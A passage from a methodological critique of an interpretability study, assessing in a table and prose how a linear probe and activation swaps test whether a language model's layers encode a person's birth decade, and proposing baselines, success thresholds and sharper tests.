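| Map class | Linear functions of the 4,096 activations, plus a constant | Yes |
| Fitting rule | Least squares with a penalty of 10,000, chosen for the lowest intervention error | Yes |
| Baseline | The error without any intervention, and the decoding accuracy available from the name alone or from a network with random layers | Only the error without an intervention |
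| Predicted effect of an intervention | Giving one person's activations another's value along the direction moves the model's answer to the other person's decade | Yes, but without saying how close the answer must come |
| Result that would refute the claim | On new names, with the penalty already fixed, the swap does no better than leaving the activations alone or swapping along a random direction with the same variance | No |

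The missing baselines matter because first names go in and out of fashion. A probe given only the name could probably predict that Mildred was born before Kevin. Without a baseline, we can't tell how much of the penalised probe's accuracy comes from what the layers add. This gap affects the decoding claim more than the intervention claim, because the swaps show that the model uses at least part of the information the direction carries.

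The prediction needs a threshold for success. A typical error of 2.7 decades would have refuted the claim if it meant that every swap should produce exactly the other person's decade, but the drop from 13.7 to 7.1 supports it if it meant only that swaps should help. A reasonable compromise would be to compare the model's answer after a swap with its answer when asked about the other person directly, so that birth years the model never learned don't count against the direction.

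A stronger test would change the question. The study always asked for the decade of birth, so the direction might represent the next digit rather than anything about the person. If it represents birth year, a swap should also change the model's answer when the prompt asks how old the person was in 2000, but not when it asks for the person's profession. The direction might instead represent the period in which someone became famous, which usually goes with birth year. People who became famous unusually late would help to separate the two. If one person was born in 1910 and another in 1950, and both became famous in 1975, a direction for birth year should have very different values for them, while a direction for the period of fame should have nearly the same value.
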